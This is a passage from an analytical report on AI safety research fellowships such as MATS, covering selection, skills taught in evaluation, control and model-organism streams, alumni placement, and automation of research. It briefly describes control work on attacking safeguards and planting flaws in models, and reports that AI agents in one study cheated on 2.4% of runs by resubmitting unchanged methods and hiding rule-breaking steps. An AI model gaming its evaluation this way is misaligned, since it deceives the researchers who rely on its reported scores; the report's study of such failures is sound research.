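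Other parts of the application did somewhat better. In MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?*, models that combined several features explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in mentors' ratings in the three cohorts. MATS describes this as less than 25%, but two of the three figures are higher. The models fitted several features to only 55 to 67 fellows, so the figures probably overstate how well MATS could predict ratings in a new cohort. Most of the variation seems to come from things an application can't show, such as the project and how well the fellow and mentor work together.

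The Summer 2026 scoring system has had one outside test. Mentors at Anthropic and OpenAI who run a joint stream gave applicants a five-hour research-engineering exercise. According to MATS's *Does our composite predict an external work-test score?*, the correlation between the central score and scores on the exercise was 0.05 among the 87 people who finished it, with a 95% interval from −0.17 to 0.26. These 87 had already passed several rounds of selection, which weakens the test. Mathematics, which is valuable to applicants in interpretability, correlated slightly negatively with scores on the exercise.

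### Skill or concern about AI risk?

In late 2025, people disputed whether MATS was selecting for the right qualities. A critic commenting on *AI safety undervalues founders* (Kidd, 2025) claimed that participants had become worse over several cohorts, and that by the end of the program half of them could not really explain why AI might threaten human existence. The critic conceded that they might be better machine-learning researchers.

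Kidd replied that measures of technical ability had consistently risen, including mentors' ratings, job placements and CodeSignal scores. The later analysis doesn't support this for mentors' ratings, at least in recent cohorts, as the average stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 from Summer 2024 to Winter 2025-26. The CodeSignal scores may well have risen, but MATS had been selecting people with that test, and the scores did not predict performance.

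Someone who attended both the Summer 2023 and Summer 2025 cohorts took a middle position. They guessed that quality had fallen slightly, with fewer very impressive people in 2025 but also fewer very weak ones. They had met some fellows who seemed never to have thought much about existential risk, but believed most were very concerned about it.

How much a fellow needs a developed view of how AI might cause a catastrophe depends on the job. A fellow without one can build a reliable test environment but would have trouble deciding which catastrophe to test for. Programs that select only for technical skill will tend to produce people who need someone else to make that decision.

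### Iterators, connectors and amplifiers

This division of labor matches the three types of researcher that MATS identified from its 2024 interviews: iterators, who run the experiments; connectors, who use theoretical arguments about AI risk to start new agendas; and amplifiers, who help teams grow by managing people and projects. MATS noted that few people fit only one type.

It counts Buck Shlegeris and Evan Hubinger, who helped start the control and model-organism agendas, as connectors. Fellows who now join streams on these agendas mostly work as iterators.

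MATS decided in 2024 to weight its intake toward iterators because they were comparatively easy to identify, train and place in jobs. It suggested that the better iterator of two postdocs with equally long careers was the one with many more papers or code contributions of similar quality, and that the faster of two people with the same CodeSignal score was the stronger. The later finding that CodeSignal scores don't predict mentors' ratings makes the second rule doubtful, although the analysis did not examine speed.

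Connectors are much harder to spot in an application. The people MATS interviewed mostly thought that identifying one takes weeks of conversation with several experts, and that connectors develop through years of reading and argument. MATS therefore warned against judging them by what they produce in a few months, and compared its role for them to a residency rather than a bootcamp. A stream that assigns a project in the second week and expects a paper by the end is not designed for them.

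Amplifiers mostly learn to manage in ordinary jobs. Team projects, such as those at LASR Labs, give fellows some practice coordinating with others, but fellows in all three kinds of stream rarely manage anyone.

The archetypes are a rough tool because they come from interviews, not measurements of how researchers work, and demand for them can change quickly. They also blur in practice. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, Kidd told Nathan Labenz that most organizations still wanted iterators, but advised iterators to build their management skills too.

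### What fellows practice

The table below lists skills that fellows would use in each kind of project. "Direct" means that a stream's description or fellows' published work shows them using the skill. "Inferred" means that the work seems to require the skill, but the evidence is indirect. Neither label means that anyone has measured whether fellows improved at the skill.

| Skill | Capability evaluations | AI control | Model organisms |
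|---|---|---|---|
| Task design | Direct: tests of dangerous skills | Direct: jobs that offer a chance to do harm | Direct: prompts that should or should not trigger the flaw |
| Transcript reading | Direct: Kinniment asks for it | Inferred | Inferred |
| Statistics | Direct: estimating rare successes | Inferred | Direct: comparing flawed models with matched controls |
| Fine-tuning | Direct, but optional: improving METR's agent | Inferred, in some projects | Direct: the usual way to plant a flaw |
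| Adversarial thinking | Direct: tests of sabotage | Direct: attacks on safeguards | Direct: flaws that are hard to detect |
| Agent infrastructure | Direct: software that gives a model tools | Direct: extending control methods to an agent that runs Linux | Inferred, and often unnecessary |
| Writing | Direct: papers and policy memos | Direct: papers and research logs | Direct: papers |

Fellows in all three streams have to turn a vague worry into something measurable, then work out whether a striking result is real. Kinniment lists experience creating model organisms as a useful extra for her evaluation stream, so at least one mentor expects skills to carry over between streams.

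The streams differ most clearly in what fellows build. Fine-tuning is routine in model-organism projects but optional in many evaluations. Control and evaluation fellows are more likely to build software in which an agent can act, which is closer to ordinary software engineering. In a 2024 discussion of MATS's interviews, an Anthropic interpretability researcher said that a recent paper by their team would have been impossible without strong research engineers. A MATS staff member then guessed that fellows who work on evaluations, demonstrations, oversight or control could become such engineers.

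Fellows may still learn less engineering than they would in an engineering job. One former participant told MATS that they would plausibly have improved more by staying in a machine-learning job, which had harder technical problems, while MATS work was faster-paced and higher-level. Another said they would otherwise have spent more time learning to code. Both participants made the right comparison, which is with what they would have been doing during those months without the fellowship, but their comments are not evidence about the average participant.

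Mentors' ratings can't show which of these skills fellows acquire. Mentors score domain skill, research execution, AI safety knowledge and mission alignment separately. MATS's *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* found that a single overall impression accounts for 60% to 69% of the variation in these scores, depending on the cohort. A mentor who thinks highly of a fellow tends to give high marks for everything. There is also no matching score from the first week, so a high mark could reflect ability the fellow already had.

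### What alumni think helped

In late 2025, MATS surveyed alumni about how the program had helped them. MATS concluded that they mostly cited professional connections and a stronger resume, and cited skills less often, but its table shows a different order.

| How MATS helped | Respondents |
|---|---|
| Increased research or technical skill | 32 |
| Strengthened resume | 30 |
| Professional connections | 24 |
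| Reference from a mentor | 21 |
| One-to-one support from the MATS team | 13 |
| Other | 6 |

Skill is the most common single answer, by a small margin. The written conclusion would be right if connections, resume and references counted as one category, since together they got 75 mentions and skill got 32. Grouping them makes some sense because all three help a person get hired without necessarily making them better at research, but three answers combined will usually get more mentions than one. MATS's *Cross-cohort validation & discovery* repeats the conclusion without the numbers, so anyone who reads only that summary will get the wrong impression of the table.

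The survey had 123 respondents, and MATS cautions that engaged and successful alumni were more likely to answer. Respondents also judged their own progress. People can usually remember who introduced them to an employer, but it is much harder for them to know how good a researcher they would have become elsewhere.

An earlier MATS survey points slightly more toward skills. In 2024, 72 alumni of the first four programs responded. Of those who had got past the first round of interviews for a job, 49% credited MATS with improving their research or technical skills, and 38% credited it with achievements that employers could easily recognize. Most of those alumni attended before control existed as an agenda, so the result may not apply to the newer streams.

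In the same survey, 82% of respondents said their peers were the most valuable part of the program or added a significant share of its value, and 72% said the same of mentorship. The less helpful mentors generally had very little time or less mentoring experience. One alumnus thought the main benefit was absorbing how experienced researchers understood the field, which could equally count as a skill or a connection.

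In Winter 2023-24, MATS asked fellows at the start and end of the program what stood in the way of a successful career. Among the obstacles that shrank most were a lack of mentorship, collaborators, and experience with a particular research agenda. More than 60% of fellows still considered their publication record an obstacle at the end. The survey measured how fellows saw their prospects rather than what they could do, but their answers suggest that they learned how to work on one agenda, which is useful though narrower than learning to do research in general.

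### The gaps employers named

John Teichman of MATS conducted the 23 interviews in late 2025. MATS used its own knowledge of the field to choose the organizations, which included AI companies, nonprofits, think tanks and government bodies. Teichman summarized his impressions rather than counting answers, so his summary describes employers' worries but not how many employers share each one. MATS also has a stake in the subject, since several of the recommendations would expand the role of programs like its own.

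For technical jobs, the interviewees named several gaps, including a lack of deeper machine-learning training and of coordination between teams. Three of these gaps are a good test of what these streams teach.

The first is working in a large codebase. Employees at AI companies have to understand software that hundreds of people have written, and change it without breaking other parts. Fellows more often write new code for one experiment, use open-source tools, or extend a test environment that their mentor already has, so a fellow who is excellent at experiments may still be unprepared for a production team. Shared environments in control research are better preparation than a solo project, but they are still much smaller than a company's internal systems. The interviewees suggested letting fellows contribute to a large shared codebase.

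Independence is harder to judge. Fellows make many decisions each day, and the organizations Teichman interviewed want people who can make them with little supervision. But some said that three months is often too short to distinguish an independent researcher from one who does well only under close guidance. A successful paper doesn't prove that a fellow is independent, because the mentor may have chosen the question, spotted the main mistake and decided when to stop. Extensions of six to twelve months give fellows more practice and employers better evidence.

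Research taste was perhaps the most important gap and the hardest to teach. For MATS, it includes finding promising directions, scoping projects well, and prioritizing without constant advice. Fellows in any stream get plenty of practice at prioritizing, but many get little at finding promising directions.

### Can a mentor's project teach the choice of questions?

LASR Labs makes a strong case for treating the choice of research question as a separate skill. Two teams can do equally good work on projects that differ enormously in importance, so LASR regards this choice as a research decision, and often the one with the largest effect. It also thinks learning to recognize promising projects often takes many years, and its opening week of judging projects is meant to start that process.

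Fellows may learn research taste by working on a mentor's project. Kidd has argued that producing a researcher often requires an apprenticeship, in which mentors pass on knowledge that they can't easily put into words. Someone who watches an experienced researcher reject four plausible experiments and run the fifth may learn more than someone who picks a question alone. According to the 2024 MATS interviews, iterators can also develop good taste by running many experiments while following wider debates in the field.

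A good project also gives beginners feedback on their judgment. A control fellow chooses which attack to try next and may learn the same day whether it was a good idea. Beginners who choose their own research question may spend months on one that could never have worked, and learn mainly that it was a bad choice.

Choosing a project also takes time. Garrett, Chu and Johannes, a team in an early MATS program under John Wentworth, spent the first of their three weeks on it, as they describe in *How (not) to choose a research project*. They settled on finding a general method for turning intuitive ideas, such as roundness, into precise mathematics. That is a very ambitious goal for newcomers, and a more experienced researcher might have suggested a smaller first step. But the team had to think about what makes a project good, which a fellow with an assigned project can avoid.

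The opposing case is that choosing an experiment and choosing a question are different skills. Researchers get feedback on an experiment within hours or days, but may need years to find out whether a question mattered. A fellow who works on a mentor's question never has to defend it against the alternatives. Even fellows who choose from a list see only ideas that a senior researcher already considers worthwhile. They learn to rank good projects, whereas someone who leads research has to come up with ideas and discard most of them.

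Apprentices may also copy a mentor's taste without learning to question it. One commenter on *AI safety undervalues founders* claimed that MATS had filled up with mentors who worked on easy but useless problems. The commenter later called this a low-effort criticism without an argument, and praised how well MATS was run. Even so, a fellow who fully adopts a mentor's taste will also adopt any mistakes the mentor makes about what matters.

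Mentor-chosen projects therefore probably teach fellows much more about choosing experiments than about choosing questions. Streams can narrow this gap through the way they introduce projects. Kinniment talks through the options with her fellows before they decide, and Phuong has her fellows look for flaws in her proposals. Both exercises show fellows how the mentor reasons, and they take little effort compared with asking every newcomer to invent a research agenda. Streams could also have each fellow write a proposal that nobody intends to carry out, and have several mentors criticize it.

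Programs could test whether any of this works. MATS already has a taste test for applicants and could give fellows a similar one at the end. Another possible measure is Anthropic's AI Safety Taste Evaluation (TASTE), which is built from experienced researchers' preferences between research proposals. Experts often disagree about proposals, so Anthropic concentrated on cases where they agree. Anthropic designed the benchmark for AI models, but a program could give fellows the same comparisons in their first and last weeks.

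That focus would make the test easier to score but less suitable for connectors, whose most valuable ideas may be ones that experienced researchers don't yet accept. A slower check would be to ask researchers from outside the stream to judge the questions fellows choose during their extensions, when mentors are less involved, without telling them who chose each question.

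## Who hires people trained this way, and how good is the evidence?

Most alumni whose careers are publicly known stay in AI safety. They work at AI companies, UK AISI, and research groups such as Redwood Research, Apollo Research and METR. But no program has published a placement rate for its evaluation, control or model-organism streams, and none has shown how many of its alumni would have found the same jobs without it.

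### What the programs claim

The programs' percentages are all high, but they cover different groups at different times. MATS states in *Advance your career in AI alignment & security* that 75% of its alumni now work in AI alignment, transparency and security. According to Blockchain.News' *Anthropic AI Fellows Program* (2025), Anthropic said it had hired 40% of its first cohort full-time and that 80% had published papers.

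| Program and date of claim | People covered | Outcome | Published research |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, 2024 | 72 survey respondents from the first four programs | 78% working on alignment or control | 68% |
| MATS, autumn 2025 | Alumni who finished before 2025 | 80% in AI safety or security, 10% co-founders of startups | – |
| MATS, autumn 2026 | Alumni in general (631 participants so far) | 75% in alignment, transparency and security | – |
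| LASR Labs, 2026 | Alumni of previous cohorts, total unpublished | 90% in AI safety or security | – |
| Astra, 2026 | First cohort, total unpublished | Over 80% in full-time AI safety jobs | – |
| Anthropic Fellows, December 2025 | First cohort, planned for 10 to 15 people | 40% joined Anthropic | 80% |
| Anthropic Fellows, autumn 2026 | Past cohorts (over 200 fellows since early 2025) | Over 35% joined Anthropic | Over 65% |

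The fall from 80% to 75% at MATS is weak evidence that its alumni are doing worse. In autumn 2025, MATS limited the 80% figure to alumni who had finished before 2025. It dropped that limit in its advertisement for the Summer 2026 cohort and applied "about 80%" to alumni in general. The number of participants has since risen from 446 to 631, so nearly 30% of them joined within about the past year and have had little time to find a job. Including them would lower the rate even if earlier alumni were doing as well as before.

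Anthropic's hiring figure is the clearest, because the company knows whom it employs, but the early figure covers very few people. If the first cohort had 10 to 15 fellows, as planned, 40% is four to six hires. The later figure covers far more people and is only slightly lower. The publication rate fell further, from 80% to just over 65%, but recent fellows may still be writing their papers. The University of Chicago's listing, *Anthropic Fellows Program*, gives only the higher number and attributes it to "one of our earlier cohorts."

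LASR Labs' 90% figure is the hardest to assess. *Do AI safety talent programmes work* (Thomas-Walters, 2026), an audit of 17 programs by an evaluation specialist from outside the field, found the figure only in recruitment posts. LASR cohorts have 12 to 16 people, so one person changes a cohort's rate by six to eight percentage points. Only two of the 17 programs published a response rate for the survey behind their claims, and none published a comparison group.

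Ryan Kidd of MATS replied that his program tries to share a lot of data, and that Coefficient Giving had investigated MATS's impact in detail but hadn't published the results. That investigation may explain the funder's confidence, but applicants and other donors can't see what it found. ML4Good, which runs AI safety training courses, responded to the audit by publishing its own assessment, which includes a response rate and a cost per outcome but no comparison group.

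### How far could missing alumni move the numbers?

The 2024 MATS survey covered roughly 157 alumni, of whom 72 (46%) answered. About 56 of those 72 were working on alignment or control. The share among all the alumni covered would be 36% if everyone who didn't answer had left the field, and 90% if they had all stayed. Neither extreme is likely, but people who have left a field have less reason to answer a survey about it.

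The 78% also includes 29% who were doing research independently, so nobody had necessarily hired them. The other 49% were working or interning. Just over half of the respondents had applied for a job and got past the first round of interviews, and 64% of those who gave details, at most 25 people, had accepted an offer. The publication rate also relies on a generous definition. The most common kind of publication was a post on the online forum LessWrong, so the rate isn't comparable with Anthropic's count of papers.

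MATS's larger survey, from the third quarter of 2025, is inconclusive. MATS breaks down the answers of 106 respondents by cohort. Adding up the cohorts in its table gives about 95% at AI safety organizations and about 81% at leading AI companies, but the written conclusions give 50% to "80%+" for AI safety organizations. A safety researcher at Anthropic could count in both categories, but 81% at leading companies is hard to believe given how many other employers MATS lists. The respondents also include 33 people from the Summer 2025 cohort or its extension, who had only just finished or were still at MATS when they answered.

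Christopher Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* is an outside count that doesn't depend on survey responses. It covers 647 people from nine fellowships, including 218 from MATS, and estimates that around 80% were still in AI safety. Clay could include only people who listed the fellowship on LinkedIn, and those who have left the field may be less likely to list it. The count also includes current fellows. Clay decided by eye who counted as working in AI safety, and described the result as directional. About 11% had gone on to another fellowship, so some may have been counted as staying in the field without having found a job.

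The definition matters most for people at AI companies. Clay estimated that about 30 of the 647 were at leading companies but not explicitly on a safety team. Three early MATS alumni told the program that they worked on AI capabilities. Two of them were at Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage that gives a model most of its general ability, and one described the job as "Alignment and pretraining." A program that counts every job at Anthropic as AI safety would count both of them.

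### Named alumni in evaluations, control and model organisms

Without placement rates by stream, the best available evidence is individual careers. MATS publishes short profiles of alumni, which usually include their mentor's name or research topic.

| Person | Work at MATS | Later work |
|---|---|---|
| Cody Rushing | AI control with Redwood Research | Control research at Redwood |
| Joseph Bloom | Interpretability, under Neel Nanda | Head of Model Transparency at UK AISI |
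| Marius Hobbhahn | Mechanistic interpretability, under Evan Hubinger | Chief executive of Apollo Research |
| Jesse Hoogland | Hubinger's stream on deceptive AI | Executive director of Timaeus, an interpretability organization |
| Johannes Treutlein | Predictive models, under Hubinger | A doctorate, then alignment stress-testing at Anthropic |
| Quentin Feuillade-Montixi | Not stated | Contractor for METR on tests of GPT-4 before its release, then co-founder of PRISM Eval |

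Of these alumni, only Rushing clearly went from a stream on one of the three subjects to a job on the same subject. Bloom and Hobbhahn went from interpretability to organizations best known for testing models, and Hoogland moved from deception to interpretability. A fellow's stream is therefore a poor guide to their later employer, at least among these early alumni. Bloom's team has since published work on detecting sandbagging, a central problem for capability evaluations.

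The evidence on model organisms jobs includes at least one direct case, a respondent to the 2024 MATS survey who was about to join Hubinger's team at Anthropic to work on them. Evidence on evaluation jobs comes mostly from lists of employers. LASR Labs says its alumni have gone to UK AISI, Apollo, the EU's AI Act office and OpenAI's dangerous-capability evaluations team. Constellation names METR, Redwood, UK AISI and CAISI among the employers of Astra's first cohort.

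METR, UK AISI, Redwood and others have hired or contracted former fellows, but the named cases aren't enough to work out how often fellows who want these jobs get them. The three former fellows who do control research at Redwood could be three of five who wanted such a job, or three of fifty. MATS also chooses which alumni to profile, so those cases may not be typical.

Founders' accounts are somewhat stronger evidence of what a program caused. Hobbhahn says that Apollo "almost certainly would not have happened without MATS." He explains that co-founders have to know and trust each other, and that MATS let them watch one another's research progress without committing to anything. This is one founder's opinion, but he describes a specific mechanism, and a new organization creates jobs as well as filling them. The founders of Timaeus made a weaker claim, telling MATS that something like their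 research agenda would probably have appeared anyway, but more than a year later.

MATS's 10% figure for founders counts people, so three alumni who co-founded the same organization count as three. MATS includes Apollo and Timaeus among its examples but does not report how many of the startups work on evaluations, control or model organisms.

### More fellows than supervisors

Thomas-Walters cites an estimate by Weronika Żurek that 2,000 to 2,500 fellows will finish research programs in 2026. If 75% to 80% of them want to stay in the field, 1,500 to 2,000 people will be looking for a position or already have one. That is three to four times MATS's Winter 2023-24 estimate of how many people worked on technical AI safety. The field has grown since then, and some people finish more than one fellowship, but the number of jobs has probably not grown this fast.

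Getting into a fellowship is already difficult, and many accept fewer than 3% of applicants. Pivotal, a research fellowship with 129 alumni, puts its own rate at around 3% and that of similar programs at 1% to 5%. MATS is a little less selective by this measure, with offers to 126 of 2,203 applicants (5.7%) for Summer 2026, according to its *How many applicants made it to each stage?*. The rate was 6.4% in the empirical track, which includes evaluations, control and model organisms.

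These rates make the field look harder to enter than it is, because people apply to several programs. Someone with an independent 3% chance at each of ten fellowships would have a 26% chance of getting into at least one. In practice the chances are correlated, so a strong applicant may get several offers while most people get none.

Fellows who finish face a shortage of supervisors. Hiring managers told MATS in late 2025 that a senior researcher can mentor only so many juniors before the quality falls. Organizations with money to spend therefore hire very few people, and prefer those who need almost no supervision. Some larger organizations had enough supervisors but faced internal limits on headcount.

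Fellowships can't easily fix this shortage, even though more people volunteer to mentor than MATS can use. A researcher can mentor far more fellows than they can manage employees. Someone who mentors two fellows in each of two yearly cohorts produces four job candidates a year, but may have time to manage only one or two permanent colleagues until those colleagues can work alone. Programs relieve the shortage only when their alumni become supervisors.

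Employers' accounts of the job market seem contradictory. *New talent is coming to AI safety*, based on 25 interviews with job-seekers and people involved in hiring, describes an organization that received 670 applications for one special-projects job. One hiring manager routinely saw at least 20 candidates per round who looked ready to advance. Yet positions stayed open for months, and some employers said they preferred a vacancy to the risk of a bad hire. Most of the job-seekers were experienced professionals from other fields, often looking for operations or policy work, so the market for research fellows may differ.

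Thomas-Walters argues that a placement makes the field larger only if the person would not have entered it otherwise and nobody equally good would have taken the job. If 20 suitable candidates were available, the program may only have changed which of them got the job. If the job would have stayed empty for six months, hiring a fellow added six months of work. Employers also save time when a program has already screened the candidates, even if this creates no extra researchers.

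### Why a reference outweighs a publication

Employers put so much weight on references largely because supervisors are scarce. An organization that can't spare anyone to train a new researcher needs to know whether the person can work alone. Someone who worked with the candidate for months knows how much the mentor contributed to a paper, which readers can't tell from the paper itself.

The reference also has to come from someone whose standards the employer knows. One interviewee complained that every professor calls their students brilliant. A mentor who has supervised twelve fellows can say that a candidate was the second best of them, and an employer who has been able to check the mentor's earlier recommendations can judge how much weight to give that.

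A paper does little to distinguish job applicants when nearly all of them have one. Suppose an employer believes that 20% of applicants can work independently, and that 80% of those people have a paper, as do 60% of the others. Learning that an applicant has a paper would then raise the probability that they can work independently from 20% to only 25%. If a trusted mentor would strongly recommend 70% of the independent applicants and 10% of the others, a strong recommendation would raise it from 20% to 64%. These numbers are invented, but the publication rates are plausible for former fellows, since more than 65% of Anthropic's fellows have published and every team at LASR Labs is supposed to submit a paper.

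MATS's own data give less support to this preference. MATS reports that references from AI safety organizations were the kind most strongly associated with selection, but that they predicted mentors' later ratings only modestly and mostly duplicated information elsewhere in the application. An applicant's publication record predicted those ratings most consistently. The publications and references all predated the fellowship, and a mentor's rating is not a measure of job performance. Still, employers may be too quick to discount papers, particularly ones that candidates wrote without much help.

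Asking for references also favors people who already know the right researchers. Astra requires two references and encourages applicants to include one from Constellation's network, so newcomers who hope to meet researchers through the fellowship may need to know one already to get in.

The hiring managers suggested that mentors fill in a standard evaluation for each fellow, covering qualities such as research taste, speed and independence. This would make references easier to compare and might help fellows with less well-known mentors. However, the separate scores may mostly reflect one overall impression, as MATS's existing ratings do.

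### Comparing fellows with near misses

A program's placement rate reflects both what the program did for its fellows and what they could already do. In the 2024 survey, 30% of MATS alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend. Thomas-Walters points out that people this motivated are the most likely to have entered the field without the program.

A fairer method would compare applicants who barely got in with those who barely missed. Selection near the cutoff is partly luck, so the two groups should be similar in ability and motivation, and a later difference in their careers would be mostly due to the program. In the full version, called a regression discontinuity design, economists plot an outcome against applicants' scores and look for a jump at the cutoff.

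Comparing applicants just above and below MATS's numerical cutoff would reveal little about the program's effect, because hardly anyone in either group attended. In Summer 2026 the cutoff came before mentors made their choices, and mentors almost never ranked people who had only just passed it. A more useful comparison is between the last people on each mentor's list to get an offer and the first on the waitlist. MATS put 63 people on its waitlist that summer, and a researcher could check what they are doing now.

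Those numbers are just large enough to detect a big effect of MATS as a whole. If 80% of the 126 people with offers and 65% of the 63 on the waitlist were working in AI safety 18 months later, the difference would be 15 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 14. This comparison would probably overstate the effect, because it would include people well above the cutoff for an offer.

A single kind of stream is much harder to study. Control and oversight mentors ranked 59 people. If two-thirds of them got offers, leaving about 20 near misses, the margin of error would be about 24 points, too wide to distinguish a 15-point effect from chance. A study would need about 135 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size. At about 20 near misses per cohort, that would take seven cohorts, or fewer if several programs pooled their data.

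Even this would measure the effect of getting into a control stream at MATS compared with whatever the near misses did instead, which might be a control project at Astra. It would not show whether control was a better choice than interpretability for the same person. A method from research on colleges could help. Dale and Krueger (2002) compared students whom the same groups of colleges had accepted and rejected, reasoning that admissions officers see qualities, such as motivation, that don't appear in the data. A researcher could similarly take applicants whom both control and interpretability mentors had ranked and compare those who joined each stream. Any one cohort may have very few such applicants.

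In an exchange with Thomas-Walters and other readers, Kidd objected that randomly choosing among the best applicants would waste the time of mentors, who volunteer and want to pick their own fellows. He also said that the most important results take 6 to 18 months to appear, which he considers a long time given how soon very advanced AI might arrive. Thomas-Walters replied that a study of past applicants would not require MATS to change how it selects fellows. The programs already have the scores, and outcomes such as employers and publications are mostly public, but the programs would need applicants' consent or another legal basis for using the data.

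Kidd also said that MATS mainly aims to get talented people into AI safety careers faster, whether or not they would have got there eventually. A study that checked only once, after 18 months, could miss this, because fellows who found jobs after six months would look the same as near misses who found them after 15. The better measure would be the time to a first AI safety job, using a definition of such jobs that researchers publish in advance and apply without knowing who had been a fellow.

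A staff member at ML4Good worried instead that most of a cohort's impact may come from its best two or three people, who are well above the cutoff. Thomas-Walters thought those people were also the most likely to succeed without help. Neither had data on this. A funder could use a near-miss study to decide whether to pay for 20 more places, but not to judge whether the program is worthwhile for its strongest fellows.

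According to *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* (2026), ML4Good, SPAR and Lateral Workshop send their strongest rejected applicants a different letter, so they already know who their near misses are. To learn whether someone equally good would have taken a fellow's job, programs would have to ask the employer. Thomas-Walters suggests asking hiring managers, when they make an offer, who else was in the final group and what they would have done if the candidate had not applied.

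## Is this training losing value as AI does more of the research?

Part of this training is losing value. AI systems can now write and run most of the code in an evaluation, control or model-organism project. Once someone has set the question and the measure of success, the best systems also choose experiments at least as well as experts. They remain much weaker at deciding what evidence would answer a question, abandoning an approach that isn't working, and judging whether a result is real. A fellow who mainly learns to run experiments on a mentor's question is therefore practicing the skills that AI is taking over fastest.

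### What agents did with whole projects

The study closest to a fellow's work came out of the Anthropic Fellows Program. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents train flaws out of small open models, roughly the reverse of building a model organism. The ten flaws included deception, social bias and a tendency to agree with users who are wrong. Five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each flaw for up to 48 hours and shared their results. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, ran it for about half an hour on one chip, and used the scores to plan its next attempt.

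For comparison, 28 safety researchers each spent up to eight hours devising a method. On all seven flaws the researchers tackled, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after 6.4 hours on average. The conditions favored the agents, because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, whereas the agents' best method was picked from about 150 attempts. It is harder to discount a second experiment, in which agents that started from a researcher's idea did no better than agents that chose their own direction.

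People still chose or built the benchmarks, which mattered a lot because agents that optimized for a single benchmark did not produce improvements that generalized. Someone also had to guard against cheating, which Chen and colleagues detected in 2.4% of 1,601 runs. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance, and some hid a step that broke the rules. At that rate, 150 attempts would include three or four cases of cheating, and anyone who picked the highest score could easily pick one of them.

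Agents did far worse without a score to optimize. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, along with six days and $3,000 to spend on running the AI model. The researchers who wrote those papers reviewed the results. The agents did all the engineering without help, but their papers got overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

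The agents' initial ideas were close to the authors' own, but the agents tested them on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as substantial findings. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half the money unspent. Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew they were reading AI-written work. A repeat of one project with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in nearly all the same ways.

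AI companies' internal records show a similar division of labor. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), agents in its research organization now do 3.1 workdays of work for every human workday, but very little of their output is high-level planning. More than half of their successes on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

None of these studies followed a complete evaluation or control project from start to finish, so applying them to fellows' work takes some inference. The likely division is:

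| Stream | Steps that agents can largely do | Steps that still need a person |
|---|---|---|
| Capability evaluations | Building test environments, running models, searching transcripts for suspicious runs | Connecting the tasks to a real threat, deciding which runs should count |
| AI control | Writing tasks and monitors, running many attacks | Judging whether the attacks are strong enough and the setting is realistic |
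| Model organisms | Generating data, fine-tuning, training many variants | Choosing a flaw worth studying, noticing a faulty comparison |

### Comparing AI systems with experts on TasteVal

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) provides the best evidence on research taste. Its benchmark measures one part of taste, the ability to design experiments and draw conclusions from them, separately from coding ability. The person or model being tested describes each experiment in words, and a coding agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, implements it, runs it and reports back. This continues until they have used 40 hours on an H100, a powerful AI chip, or 120 hours have passed.

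The eight tasks are open-ended problems in AI development, including choosing training data, fine-tuning models and making them resist hostile prompts. Jaffe and Sherburn keep the tasks secret so that models can't learn the answers in training, but they published an example that isn't in the benchmark. The researcher has to pick the best 500 million tokens for training a small language model from a pool of about 5 billion in nine languages.

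Twenty-four experts took part, some of whom had recently worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or the University of Oxford. Each first spent 4 to 16 hours studying the relevant field, and none was allowed to use AI to design experiments or interpret results. At least two experts attempted each task under the same limits as the models, and the best attempt became the standard for comparison.

The main measure is a compute multiplier:

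compute multiplier = expert's chip hours to reach a score / model's chip hours to reach the same score

Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier of the 20 models tested, at 2.3, so it would need about 17 hours to reach a result that took the best expert 40. A run cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert, and the difference was mostly the expert's pay. The 95% confidence interval for the multiplier is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, and Opus 5.5 refused one of the eight tasks. The best expert was also the best of only about three people per task, so the leading researcher on a subject might do better.

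The multiplier of the best models, which reflects how quickly they reach good answers, has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. Opus 4.8, which powered the agents in both of the whole-project studies above, scored only 0.84. The quality of models' final results has improved more slowly, doubling every 14.6 months with no sign of acceleration.

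Several of the benchmark's other results show what experts can still add. In the transcripts Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest experts first measured how much scores varied between identical runs, then ignored any single-run improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. A fellow who repeats runs with different seeds when comparing a flawed model with its control is doing something a leading AI system often doesn't do.

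The models also benefited from having a clear score to aim for. In versions of four tasks that hid the scoring method, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With only four tasks, the fall could be due to chance. The comparison also somewhat disadvantages the model, because the experts had known the scoring method. But hidden or missing measures of success are normal in safety research, where nobody can directly score whether a safeguard would stop a future model.

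Originality is a less convincing human advantage. An AI system classified 540 of the models' final submissions, along with the experts' submissions, and found no genuinely new component in any of them. Most of the experts' submissions and most of the better model runs combined existing techniques.

### Will research taste stay scarce?

*TasteVal* weakens the view that taste as a whole will stay scarce. Choosing the next experiment is a large part of what people mean by taste, and at least one model now does it more efficiently than experts when the goal is clear. This is awkward for fellowships because choosing experiments is the main part of taste that mentor-chosen projects teach.

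The benchmark does not test how well models choose research questions. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) comes closer, using 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals. About 60% of the time, Claude Fable 5 picked the proposal that experienced researchers preferred, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. Most models did little better than guessing. The margin of error for each model is about ten percentage points, and newer models have come out since.

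Researchers' own taste also looked less reliable than the 77% suggests. Before they discussed the proposals with each other, they agreed only about 53% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Discussion and the removal of less confident judgments raised this to 68%, and keeping only pairs with clearly different scores raised it to 77%. If experts often disagree about which question is better, it is hard to show that a fellow has learned to choose well or that an AI system has failed to.

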